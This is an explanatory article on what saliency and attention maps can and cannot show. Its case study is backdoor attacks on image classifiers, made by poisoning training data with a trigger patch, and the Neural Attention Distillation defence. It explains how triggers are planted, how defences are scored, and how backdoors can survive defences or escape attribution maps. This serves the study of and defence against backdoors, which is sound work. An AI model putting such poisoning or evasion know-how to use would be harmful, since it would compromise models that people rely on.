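# What attention and saliency maps can and cannot show about how neural networks and backdoor defences work

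## What do attention and saliency maps show, and what is a mechanistic claim?

A saliency map is a picture that shows how important each part of one input supposedly is to a model's output. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its saliency map is usually a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours on the pixels that have the highest importance scores. For text models, the colours are on words. Feature attribution is the wider family of methods that assign importance scores to the features of an input, whether or not anyone draws the result.

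Some researchers use attention and saliency maps to show which part of a photograph a prediction was based on. Others use them to explain the network itself, or why a change to its training worked. An explanation of the network is a mechanistic claim, meaning a claim about which internal parts of the network produce a behaviour and how. A heatmap over an input doesn't show those parts, so a mechanistic claim based on one needs other evidence.

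### Backdoor attacks

Research on backdoors is a good case for studying that step. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input carries the trigger, the pattern or condition that activates it. Attackers often plant one by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. For example, an attacker might paste a small white square into the corner of a few hundred training photographs of road signs and relabel them all "speed limit". A network trained on both the altered and unaltered photographs classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it classifies almost anything with a white square in the corner as "speed limit".

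Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. If the network gets 9,400 of 10,000 untouched test photographs right, its clean accuracy is 94%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the network labels 980 of 1,000 stamped photographs of other signs as "speed limit", the attack success rate is 98%. A good defence lowers the attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy.

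Both figures are counts of outputs, so they don't show why a defence worked. Retraining might have erased whatever inside the network detects the square, or it might have left the detector in place and weakened its link to the output. In the second case, a little more training could bring the backdoor back. Researchers tend to use heatmaps to try to answer this question, as they did for Neural Attention Distillation, a defence that trains a poisoned network to match the heatmaps of a fine-tuned copy of itself.

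### Four ways to score a pixel

The oldest of the common maps is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives to class $c$ for an image $I$, and computed its derivative at the photograph $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map plots the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels), which is how fast the class score changes per unit of a very small change to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues argued from the linear case, where a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance, and then treated the network as approximately linear close to $I_0$. They expected high-scoring pixels to be on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with 46.4% error. The winner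 had 29.9% error but, unlike their method, had been trained on object locations. Theirs is a respectable result for locating objects, but it does not measure how much the network relied on those pixels.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a different quantity, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The two maps can rank pixels differently even in a simple model. If the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the gradient map gives 3 and 1, which ranks the first pixel higher. Gradient times input gives 3 and 10, which ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while gradient times input measures how much each pixel contributes to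 it.

Both can fail completely where the function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient map and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$:

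$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number is feature $i$'s share of the difference in output between the baseline and the input. The shares always add up to that difference, a property called completeness. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

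The choice of baseline can hide a trigger from Integrated Gradients. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so if the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. If an attacker's trigger were a black square instead of a white one, it would get zero attribution however strongly the network responded to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that their method, Integrated Gradients, is the only one of its kind to satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, including equal scores for features that play interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, adds that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how that choice can change the scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two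 features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature and none to the second. A rule from economics, which averages over the orders in which the features could be added, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Setting the second feature to zero would take the output from 1 to 0, so a feature can score zero under Integrated Gradients even when the output depends on it.

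Grad-CAM starts from the inside of the network. A convolutional network processes an image through layers, each of which holds a stack of small grids called channels, and each channel responds to some pattern at each place on its grid. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the class score over each channel $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and added the channels up with those weights:

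$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The map's value at each location measures how strongly that location activates the channels that, on average, raise the score of class $c$. The map is coarse because the last layer's grid is coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. When the map is stretched over a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can't distinguish a trigger of a few pixels from the rest of its cell.

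### Two things called attention

The word "attention" has two technical meanings that share little beyond the name.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention is a step of the computation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each position in a text has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer compares one position's query with every key and divides the results by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, so an attention weight sets how much of one position's content passes to another.

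Suppose a position draws on two others, A and B, with rescaled scores of 2.2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, so a heatmap would show A as bright and B as almost dark. If A's value is 0.1 and B's is 5, the output is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59, and 0.5 of it comes from B. The weights give the exact mixing proportions, but a reader who treats them as contributions would wrongly conclude that A contributed more than B. A model also produces many sets of weights for each input. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the encoder, which processes the source sentence, has six layers with eight attention computations each. One sentence therefore produces 48 sets of weights, and a single heatmap can show only one of them or an average.

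Convolutional networks of the ordinary kind have no such step. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, nonetheless defined "attention" for them, as a summary of how active a layer is at each place:

$$F^p_{\text{sum}}(A) = \sum_{k} |A^k|^p$$

"Paying More Attention to Attention" calls the result an activation-based attention map, and also uses "attention" for the gradient at the input. The paper states its assumption that the size of a unit's activation indicates its importance for the input at hand. The supporting evidence is mostly visual and correlational. The maps peaked on objects, and did so more clearly in more accurate networks. The paper's main interest is in training. When a small "student" network was trained to imitate the maps of a larger "teacher", the student's error on the CIFAR-10 image set fell from 8.77% to 7.93% in one pairing. Maps can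 improve training in this way without being accurate explanations.

Such a map can differ greatly from what determines the output. For example, a layer might have two channels on a two-by-two grid, with a class score equal to the sum of the values in channel 2. Channel 1 then has no effect on the score.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
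| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation-based attention map, p = 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation-based attention map, p = 2 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM for this class | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The activation-based map peaks at the top left, and raising $p$ sharpens the peak. Yet setting that activation to zero would leave the class score at 4. The spot is dark in the Grad-CAM map because Grad-CAM's weights come from the gradient of the score, while the activation-based map does not depend on later layers. Suppose an attacker put the white square at the top left. A defence that cut every link from channel 1 to the output would disable the backdoor completely, but the activation-based map of this layer would not change.

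### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging an explanation that are often confused, although an explanation can meet either one without the other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the output.

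Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model. This applies directly to backdoor heatmaps, where a map that lights up the white square before a defence and the road sign afterwards is extremely plausible because everyone involved already knows where the square is.

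They treated a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which researchers can test, for example by erasing the highest-scoring parts and checking whether the output changes. They warned that this kind of test assumes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they did not endorse. A trigger made of two patches that work only together would violate that assumption, because erasing either patch removes the whole effect. They also thought it unhelpful to label explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, since any simplified explanation will be wrong on some input. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. A defender needs heatmaps that are faithful on triggered inputs, and good results on ordinary photographs are weak evidence of that.

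*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses both terms and adds a third, utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its users reach their goal.

### Claims in order of strength

Someone who prints a heatmap of a poisoned network might want it to support any of the following:

1. This region scores high. (The corner with the white square is bright.)
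2. The output depends on it. (Cover the square and the answer changes.)
3. This internal part causes the behaviour. (Switch off one channel and the attack success rate collapses.)
4. This is how the part works. (The channel detects white squares and adds to the "speed limit" score.)
5. This will hold for new inputs or attacks. (The same defence will stop a trigger nobody has tried yet.)

A correctly computed map shows that the region scores high, but little more. Testing whether the output depends on that region requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal part of the model and measuring the effect. Gradient maps do capture a limited kind of dependence, on changes too small to see. Pasting in a white square is a large change, and the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the effects of small and large changes can differ.

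Mechanistic claims are about a network's internal parts. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines its field as the search for components whose activations are causally responsible for specific behaviours. An activation-based attention map comes from inside the network, but it is poorly suited to that search because adding over channels discards which channel was active. Swapping the two channels in the table above would leave the map unchanged. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden states instead of text, similarly argues that visualisation can reveal correlated structure without establishing mechanism.

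Showing that a component causes an effect does not establish what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, but after a permanent lesion to that region the bird recovers. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. A researcher who concluded from the silencing that the region produces the song would be wrong, even though the silencing did stop the song. Similarly, when someone disables an attention component in a neural network, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

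Hu and colleagues also ask what stays the same when the training run, task or model size changes, since a mechanism may keep its overall organisation while different units implement it. Claims about backdoors must meet a stricter standard, because an attacker who knows the defence can choose the next trigger to defeat it.

The order is rough. A defence could keep working against new attacks for reasons nobody understands, and Hu and colleagues describe their own steps as questions to revisit in no fixed order. But each claim on the list needs evidence beyond what supports the claims above it.

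### Two published uses of a map

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained very small networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. One network, with 24 hidden units, was trained to distinguish 4s from 9s. For a 4 that it classified correctly, the saliency map was bright on the vertical stem and the horizontal cross-bar. For a 4 that it misclassified as a 9, the cross-bar was dim. Kumar called this "direct visual evidence" that the network made the error because it relied too little on the cross-bar.

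Kumar made the maps by adding 0.01 to one pixel at a time and recording the absolute change in the output. A dim cross-bar therefore means that tiny changes to its pixels barely moved the output for that image. The network may still have used the bar. Its hidden units output zero below a threshold. Suppose the bar had pushed a unit that favours "9" far below its threshold. Adding 0.01 to a pixel would leave that unit off, so the map would show no effect through it, even though erasing the bar would switch the unit back on. The error could then have come from another stroke that outweighed the bar. Taking absolute values also hides whether a bright pixel pushed the output towards 4 or towards 9.

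The obvious test is to thicken or erase the cross-bar, on this digit and on other misclassified 4s, and see whether the classification changes. In a separate experiment, Kumar blanked out patches of 7 by 7 pixels, but at random positions and to measure robustness. The explanation is plausible because the cross-bar is what a person would look for, and it may well be right, but the only published evidence for it is a low score on one image.

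Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) drew a more cautious conclusion from more suggestive maps in *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*. Their networks sort crystals into 99 symmetry classes from X-ray diffraction patterns, which are rows of peaks. A missing peak often distinguishes one class from another, so a good classifier should use faint detail. In an early comparison, the attention maps of their transformers covered minor peaks as well as major ones, while Grad-CAM on a convolutional network concentrated on the tallest. This fits the hypothesis that transformers do better because they pick up the faint cues, but the comparison is between attention weights and Grad-CAM scores, which are different quantities.

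Baggett and colleagues wrote that such maps are useful diagnostics but "not direct proofs of mechanism". They then made six new maps from a later, better-calibrated version of the model, three for correct answers and three for errors. Much of the attention fell outside the observed peaks. The maps for errors showed somewhat more attention in the gaps between peaks than the maps for correct answers did. The researchers judged this difference modest and declined to present the maps as proof that the network reasons from missing peaks.

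They got firmer evidence about the inside of the model by removing a component they had given it, which encodes each position in the pattern according to the geometry of diffraction. Without this component, the part of the network that spells out symmetry rules stopped producing any valid combination on both of their main sets of real minerals. That result supports a causal claim about the component but doesn't show how it works.

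## What did a well-known backdoor defence conclude from its heatmaps?

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is a defence for someone who has received a poisoned network and has a small set of clean images. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses activation-based attention maps both in the training that removes the backdoor and afterwards as evidence that the training worked.

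### How the defence works

The defender needs a set of clean images about 5% the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, that is 2,500 images. The defender copies the poisoned network and fine-tunes the copy, training it a little further on the clean images for ten epochs (passes through the data). This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on. The original poisoned network is the student.

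The defender then trains the student on the same clean pictures with two aims at once: to classify them correctly and to produce maps like the teacher's. At layer $l$, the map is the sum that Zagoruyko and Komodakis defined, with $p = 2$:

$$\mathcal{A}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^2$$

where $F^l_i$ is the $i$-th of the layer's $C$ channels. The network that Li and colleagues tested has three groups of layers, and they took one map after each group. The distillation loss measures how far apart the maps of the teacher ($T$) and the student ($S$) are:

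$$L_{\text{NAD}}(F^l_T, F^l_S) = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Dividing each map by its own length removes its overall brightness, so the loss depends only on the pattern. Suppose each map had two cells, with values 3 and 4 in the teacher and 6 and 8 in the student. Both maps would become 0.6 and 0.8, and the loss would be zero. If the student's values were 4 and 3 instead, the loss would be about 0.28.

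The total loss adds this to the ordinary classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} L_{\text{NAD}}\big(F^l_T(x), F^l_S(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of clean images with their labels, $K$ is the number of layer groups, and $\beta$ is the weight given to the maps. Li and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 50,000. The training uses no triggered images.

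### The results

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, three of which use a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. BadNets puts a checkerboard in the bottom right corner, and the Trojan attack computes its patch from the network. The clean-label attack (CL) leaves every training label correct but distorts images of the target class so that the network learns to rely on the patch. The other three attacks cover the whole image with a noise pattern (Blend), a wave pattern (SIG) or an artificial reflection (Refool). Li and colleagues tested Refool on a dataset of traffic signs and the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

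The comparison included three other defences: plain fine-tuning on the same clean pictures, fine-pruning, and mode connectivity repair (MCR). Fine-pruning deletes the units that respond least to clean pictures and then fine-tunes the network. MCR trains a path of networks between two endpoints and picks one from partway along it. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
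|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| CL | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |

NAD had the lowest attack success rate on four attacks and was a close second to MCR on the other two. It reduced average clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%, a slightly smaller drop than with any of the other defences. With only 1% of the training data, NAD reduced the average attack success rate to 35.93%.

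These are good results: on these networks, with these triggers, the attacks mostly stopped working.

### What the maps seemed to show

Li and colleagues used heatmaps to show what had changed inside the networks. They took one triggered image for BadNets and one for CL, and drew maps at all three depths for the poisoned network and each repaired version. They also proposed such maps more generally as "an intuitive way to evaluate the performance of backdoor defense mechanisms".

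The poisoned networks' maps were bright on the trigger at every depth. For the BadNets image, Li and colleagues reported that the deepest map was almost dark in the trigger's corner after fine-tuning, MCR or NAD. For the CL image, they concluded that only MCR and NAD drew the network's attention away from the trigger.

The interpretation of the BadNets heatmaps roughly agrees with the table, where Fine-pruning is the only defence that failed. But nothing in the heatmaps indicated that fine-tuning left more than three times as many successful attacks as MCR or NAD.

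For CL, the paper's reading of the heatmaps doesn't match the attack success rates. Fine-pruning left a rate of 29.88% and MCR left 32.95%, so the two defences did about equally well, but the paper read the maps as showing that MCR had succeeded and Fine-pruning had failed. It also grouped Fine-pruning with fine-tuning, which left 75.08%. Someone who chose a defence from these maps would have rejected Fine-pruning in favour of MCR without getting a lower attack success rate.

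A three-point gap is too small to show that Fine-pruning was better. Li and colleagues also tried maps that average the activations over the channels instead of summing them, and their results suggest how much such figures can vary. The average is the sum divided by the number of channels, and the loss divides every map by its own length, so by their formulas both versions give the same loss. Yet with unsquared activations, the attack success rate for BadNets after five epochs was 12.28% with the average and 6.89% with the sum. That difference must come from chance variation between runs or from some detail of the code. Fine-pruning and MCR are best treated as tied on CL, but the maps did not suggest a tie.

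One problem is that each map describes a single image, while an attack success rate is measured over thousands. If the trigger still works on 30% of images after a defence, the image in the figure could be one of those or one on which the trigger fails. Li and colleagues don't report how each repaired network classified the pictured images.

They also took brightness as support for NAD, whose map of the CL image was brighter than MCR's away from the trigger. But brightness depends on the size of the activations, which is a poor basis for comparing different networks. In a simple network of ReLU layers (whose units output zero below a threshold), doubling one layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but makes a map of that layer's squared activations four times as bright.

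The comparison also favours NAD because NAD trains on almost the same maps that the figure displays, computed with the same formula at the same three depths. None of the other defences trained on these maps. The figure uses triggered images while NAD's loss uses clean ones, so the training did not guarantee a dark corner. Even so, a tidy map after NAD is weaker evidence than an equally tidy map after MCR.

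Moving activity off the trigger's region can't explain how NAD works against all six attacks. Blend, SIG and Refool have no such region because their triggers fill the image, yet NAD reduced their success rates to about 4% or less. Li and colleagues also tested a version of BadNets with the trigger in the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are and a heatmap could hardly separate the trigger from the object. They expected this to make NAD much less effective, since the trigger would shift the map very little. But with the strongest trigger, NAD left an attack success rate of 5.83%, compared with 90.77% for fine-tuning.

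### Other explanations for the drop

The maps fit several explanations for why NAD lowered the attack success rate. The simplest is ordinary fine-tuning, since the student trains on clean pictures with the usual classification loss. Fine-tuning alone lowered the average rate by 61.68 points, about two-thirds of NAD's 91.82. On SIG and Refool, it produced most of NAD's reduction.

Data augmentation is another possible explanation. During training, Li and colleagues randomly shifted and flipped the pictures and blanked out a square in each one (Cutout). They suggested that the black edges left by shifting might resemble the BadNets trigger, so that the network unlearns the trigger by accident. The details of the augmentation seem to matter a lot. In their main fine-tuning runs, which blanked out squares of 9 by 9 pixels, SIG's attack success rate was 9.18%. In a separate test of Cutout with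 squares of 3 by 3 pixels, it was 99.95%. The settings may have differed in other ways, but neither run used the map loss, so something other than the maps caused the difference of more than 90 percentage points.

The map loss could also work as a regulariser, a penalty that changes how the network trains without conveying anything specific about the trigger. Some of the training figures fit this. In the first epoch of NAD on a BadNets network, clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25%, and the attack success rate fell to 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, while the attack success rate was only 4.21%. The penalty may disrupt the network, which then relearns the task from clean pictures alone. If so, a different disruptive penalty might work as well.

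A separate problem is that Li and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to a different value for each attack, while a real defender doesn't know which attack they face. They did propose a practical rule that needs no knowledge of the trigger, which is to raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. But the gap between NAD and defences without such a tuned setting may be partly due to the tuning.

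Li and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first is that a trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels, so a sum over channels captures it better than the raw activations do. When they tested this by making the student match the teacher's raw activations instead of the maps, the attack success rate for BadNets was 98.44%, against 3.81% with the maps. Summing therefore made a large difference, though only for one attack. Plain fine-tuning had left the rate at 17.18%, so matching the teacher more closely isn't what removes the backdoor. Matching raw activations may have failed because the student and teacher began as the same network, so the penalty mostly held the student where it started.

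The second part of the claim, that the maps pass a training signal to the backdoor's units even when clean images don't activate them, is wrong for the squared maps if a channel outputs zero. The derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, which is zero when $F_i$ is zero, so the map loss gives that channel no signal, and it gives a weakly active channel only a weak one.

Neither part of the loss explains how a student can end up much cleaner than its teacher. Fine-tuning left the CL attack working on 75.08% of images, and the teacher is a fine-tuned network, so it probably kept much of that backdoor, while the attack worked on only 9.18% of images against the student. The teacher's own map loss is zero by definition, and its classification loss is low because it has already trained on the student's training images, so a clean network's total loss can't be much lower. The extra removal must therefore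 depend on the path that training takes, which a theory of removal would have to describe. Li and colleagues found that a student trained for 20 epochs can overfit to its partly purified teacher, and they recommended stopping early. That fits the idea that the student does best before it fully matches the teacher.

### Changing the teacher

The best evidence in *Neural Attention Distillation* about why the method works comes from experiments that swap the teacher network. In two of these, on CIFAR-10, the student was a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned network. The attack success rate fell only slightly when the teacher was the original poisoned network, but it fell drastically when the teacher was also fine-tuned.

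Both students started from the same point and were trained on the same clean pictures with the same kind of loss. If extra training, augmentation or any map penalty were enough, both should have improved by a similar amount. The difference shows that something about the teacher matters. The heatmaps couldn't have shown this, because they compare whole defences, which differ in many ways.

Li and colleagues trained a third teacher from scratch on the clean 5%, so it had never seen poisoned data. With the original poisoned network as its student, the average attack success rate fell by more than 80%. The student lost more clean accuracy than usual because the teacher, trained on so few pictures, was a poor classifier. They repeated this for BadNets with teachers of five different sizes and shapes, and the attack success rate always ended between 2.95% and 4.68%. The teachers had clean accuracies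 of only 61% to 65%, but their students kept 74% to 79%, so the students were not simply copies of their teachers.

These experiments vary the training recipe, so they support the causal claim that which teacher supplies the maps affects how much of the backdoor survives. They do not show which property of the teacher matters. Li and colleagues did not try a teacher with meaningless maps, such as an untrained network, which would have helped to separate the effect of the maps' content from the effect of the disruption they cause. The experiments also do not identify which units carried the backdoor or what happened to them.

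### How NAD has fared since

Later tests mostly found that NAD had a much smaller advantage over fine-tuning, and sometimes none. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran the broadest comparison, with 122,236 experiments on 16 defences, eight attacks, three datasets and four kinds of network. NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning overall, but its loss of clean accuracy varied more. They also questioned the method's logic because the fine-tuned teacher may still carry the backdoor. They added that defenders can't observe the attack success rate, so they can't use it to tune settings such as $\beta$.

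Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*From Toxic to Trustworthy*, 2024) and Huo and Wolter (*NT-ML*, 2025) used NAD as a baseline for their own new defences. Xu, Xu and Zhu (*TARE*, 2026) audited how researchers measure the downsides of a defence, and ran NAD both in the public benchmark BackdoorBench and in their own code. The table compares the attack success rates (%) from these papers with those from the original work.

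| Test | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of six attacks | 37.36 | 7.22 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average over attacks | 60.62 | 49.49 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10, average of six attacks | 13.19 | 11.97 |
| Huo and Wolter, traffic signs, average of six attacks | 35.05 | 25.06 |
| Xu and colleagues, BadNets in BackdoorBench | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, BadNets in their own code | 37 | 48 |

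The rows differ in network, attacks and settings, so only comparisons within a row are fair. People who propose a new defence also have little incentive to tune an old one carefully. That concern applies less to Dunnett and colleagues or to Xu and colleagues, who had no rival defence to promote.

The last two rows are for the same attack, and NAD left 1.4% in one set-up and 48% in the other. Xu and colleagues found similar swings elsewhere. They counted a backdoor as cleared if at most 5% of triggered images still worked. In BackdoorBench, NAD and fine-tuning each cleared BadNets in all 11 repetitions. But on four other attacks, including Blend and Refool, fine-tuning, Fine-pruning and NAD cleared one case out of 69 between them. The three defences cleared BadNets in all 33 cases when the poisoned network was originally trained on the benchmark's normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when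 the learning rate never decreased during that training. An explanation of NAD's success based only on the trigger and the maps therefore leaves out conditions that can decide whether the defence works.

A low attack success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone, either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that the original triggers worked on only about 7% to 10% of images after NAD, but other patterns, computed separately for each image, still produced the attacker's chosen class 63% to 85% of the time. They argue that defences can suppress one trigger and leave the backdoor in place. Some of these patterns may be ordinary adversarial examples, small changes that fool even networks without a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how much of the backdoor survived.

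NAD has done poorly on newer kinds of model that it was not designed for. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers could not apply NAD directly to the part of the model that processes language, so they adapted it to the part that processes images. The attack success rate fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on ordinary questions fell by about three points. *BadBone* (2026) reports that NAD also failed to stop a backdoor in backbone models, which are large image models that others adapt to specific tasks. Both papers present attacks, so the researchers had little reason to make the defence work as well as it could.

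### Heatmaps in other defences

Zhang and colleagues removed the separate teacher. They attached small classifiers at several depths of one poisoned network and trained the shallower parts to match the map of the deepest part, using the same formula and loss as NAD. They call this self-attention distillation, although the maps are again summed activations. In their tests, the average attack success rate after this training was 4.49%. They explain this mainly by proposing that parts of a network carry the backdoor to different degrees and can clean one another, and they cite NAD's success as support.

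Another defence, SAGE, matches maps in the opposite direction. Huo and Wolter say it makes the deep layers imitate the shallow ones because deep layers pick up fine details such as a subtle trigger. Each defence's explanation sounds reasonable by itself, but the two conflict over which layers should be the teacher, so the success of either defence is weak evidence for its explanation.

Huo and Wolter use heatmaps to explain their own defence, NT-ML, though it doesn't train on summed maps. In Grad-CAM maps for an image of a truck with a trigger in the corner, the poisoned network's map was bright on the trigger, while the map after the first stage of the defence highlighted the truck's body more. Huo and Wolter acknowledge that the trigger still had some influence at that stage, when the attack success rate was still 45.89%. They also note, about a later figure, that such pictures can't properly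 show the removal of triggers that cover the whole image.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses heatmaps in a way that is much easier to justify. It aims to detect triggered images as they arrive at a network. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most supports the predicted class, and subtracts regions that also support other likely classes. It then cuts out what is left, pastes it onto many clean images and counts how often the network switches to the suspicious class.

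A large patch could change predictions just by covering the object, so Chou and colleagues pasted a patch of the same shape filled with noise or another inert pattern, and measured how confident the network remained. A real trigger should change the network's predictions on clean images, while the inert patch should have little effect. In their tests, SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36% of ordinary images.

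The defence uses the heatmap only to choose a region to test, and bases its decision on what the network does when that region is pasted onto another image. If Grad-CAM highlights a harmless region, this test usually reveals the mistake. But if Grad-CAM misses the trigger, there is nothing useful to paste, so the method is limited to triggers that occupy a compact part of the image.

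## Does a saliency map depend on what the network has learned?

Anyone who judges a backdoor defence by its heatmaps assumes that the heatmaps would look different if the network had learned something else. Researchers can check this with a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism being studied. This is usually the same network with random weights. If both networks give much the same heatmap, the heatmap can't be evidence of anything the trained network learned.

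### The two tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. For the weight test, they computed a trained network's saliency map for an image, replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and computed the map for the same image again. Then they randomised the next layer down too, and continued until no trained weights remained. At each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. They also randomised single layers while the others kept their trained weights.

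The label test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The second network is trained until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. It has to memorise those images to do this, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used the smaller networks. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. They computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index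 (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of edges in the maps.

One of the methods they tested, Guided Backpropagation, computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
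| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Barely changed | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled | Signs changed, but the digit's shape was still visible |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also barely changed in the weight test.

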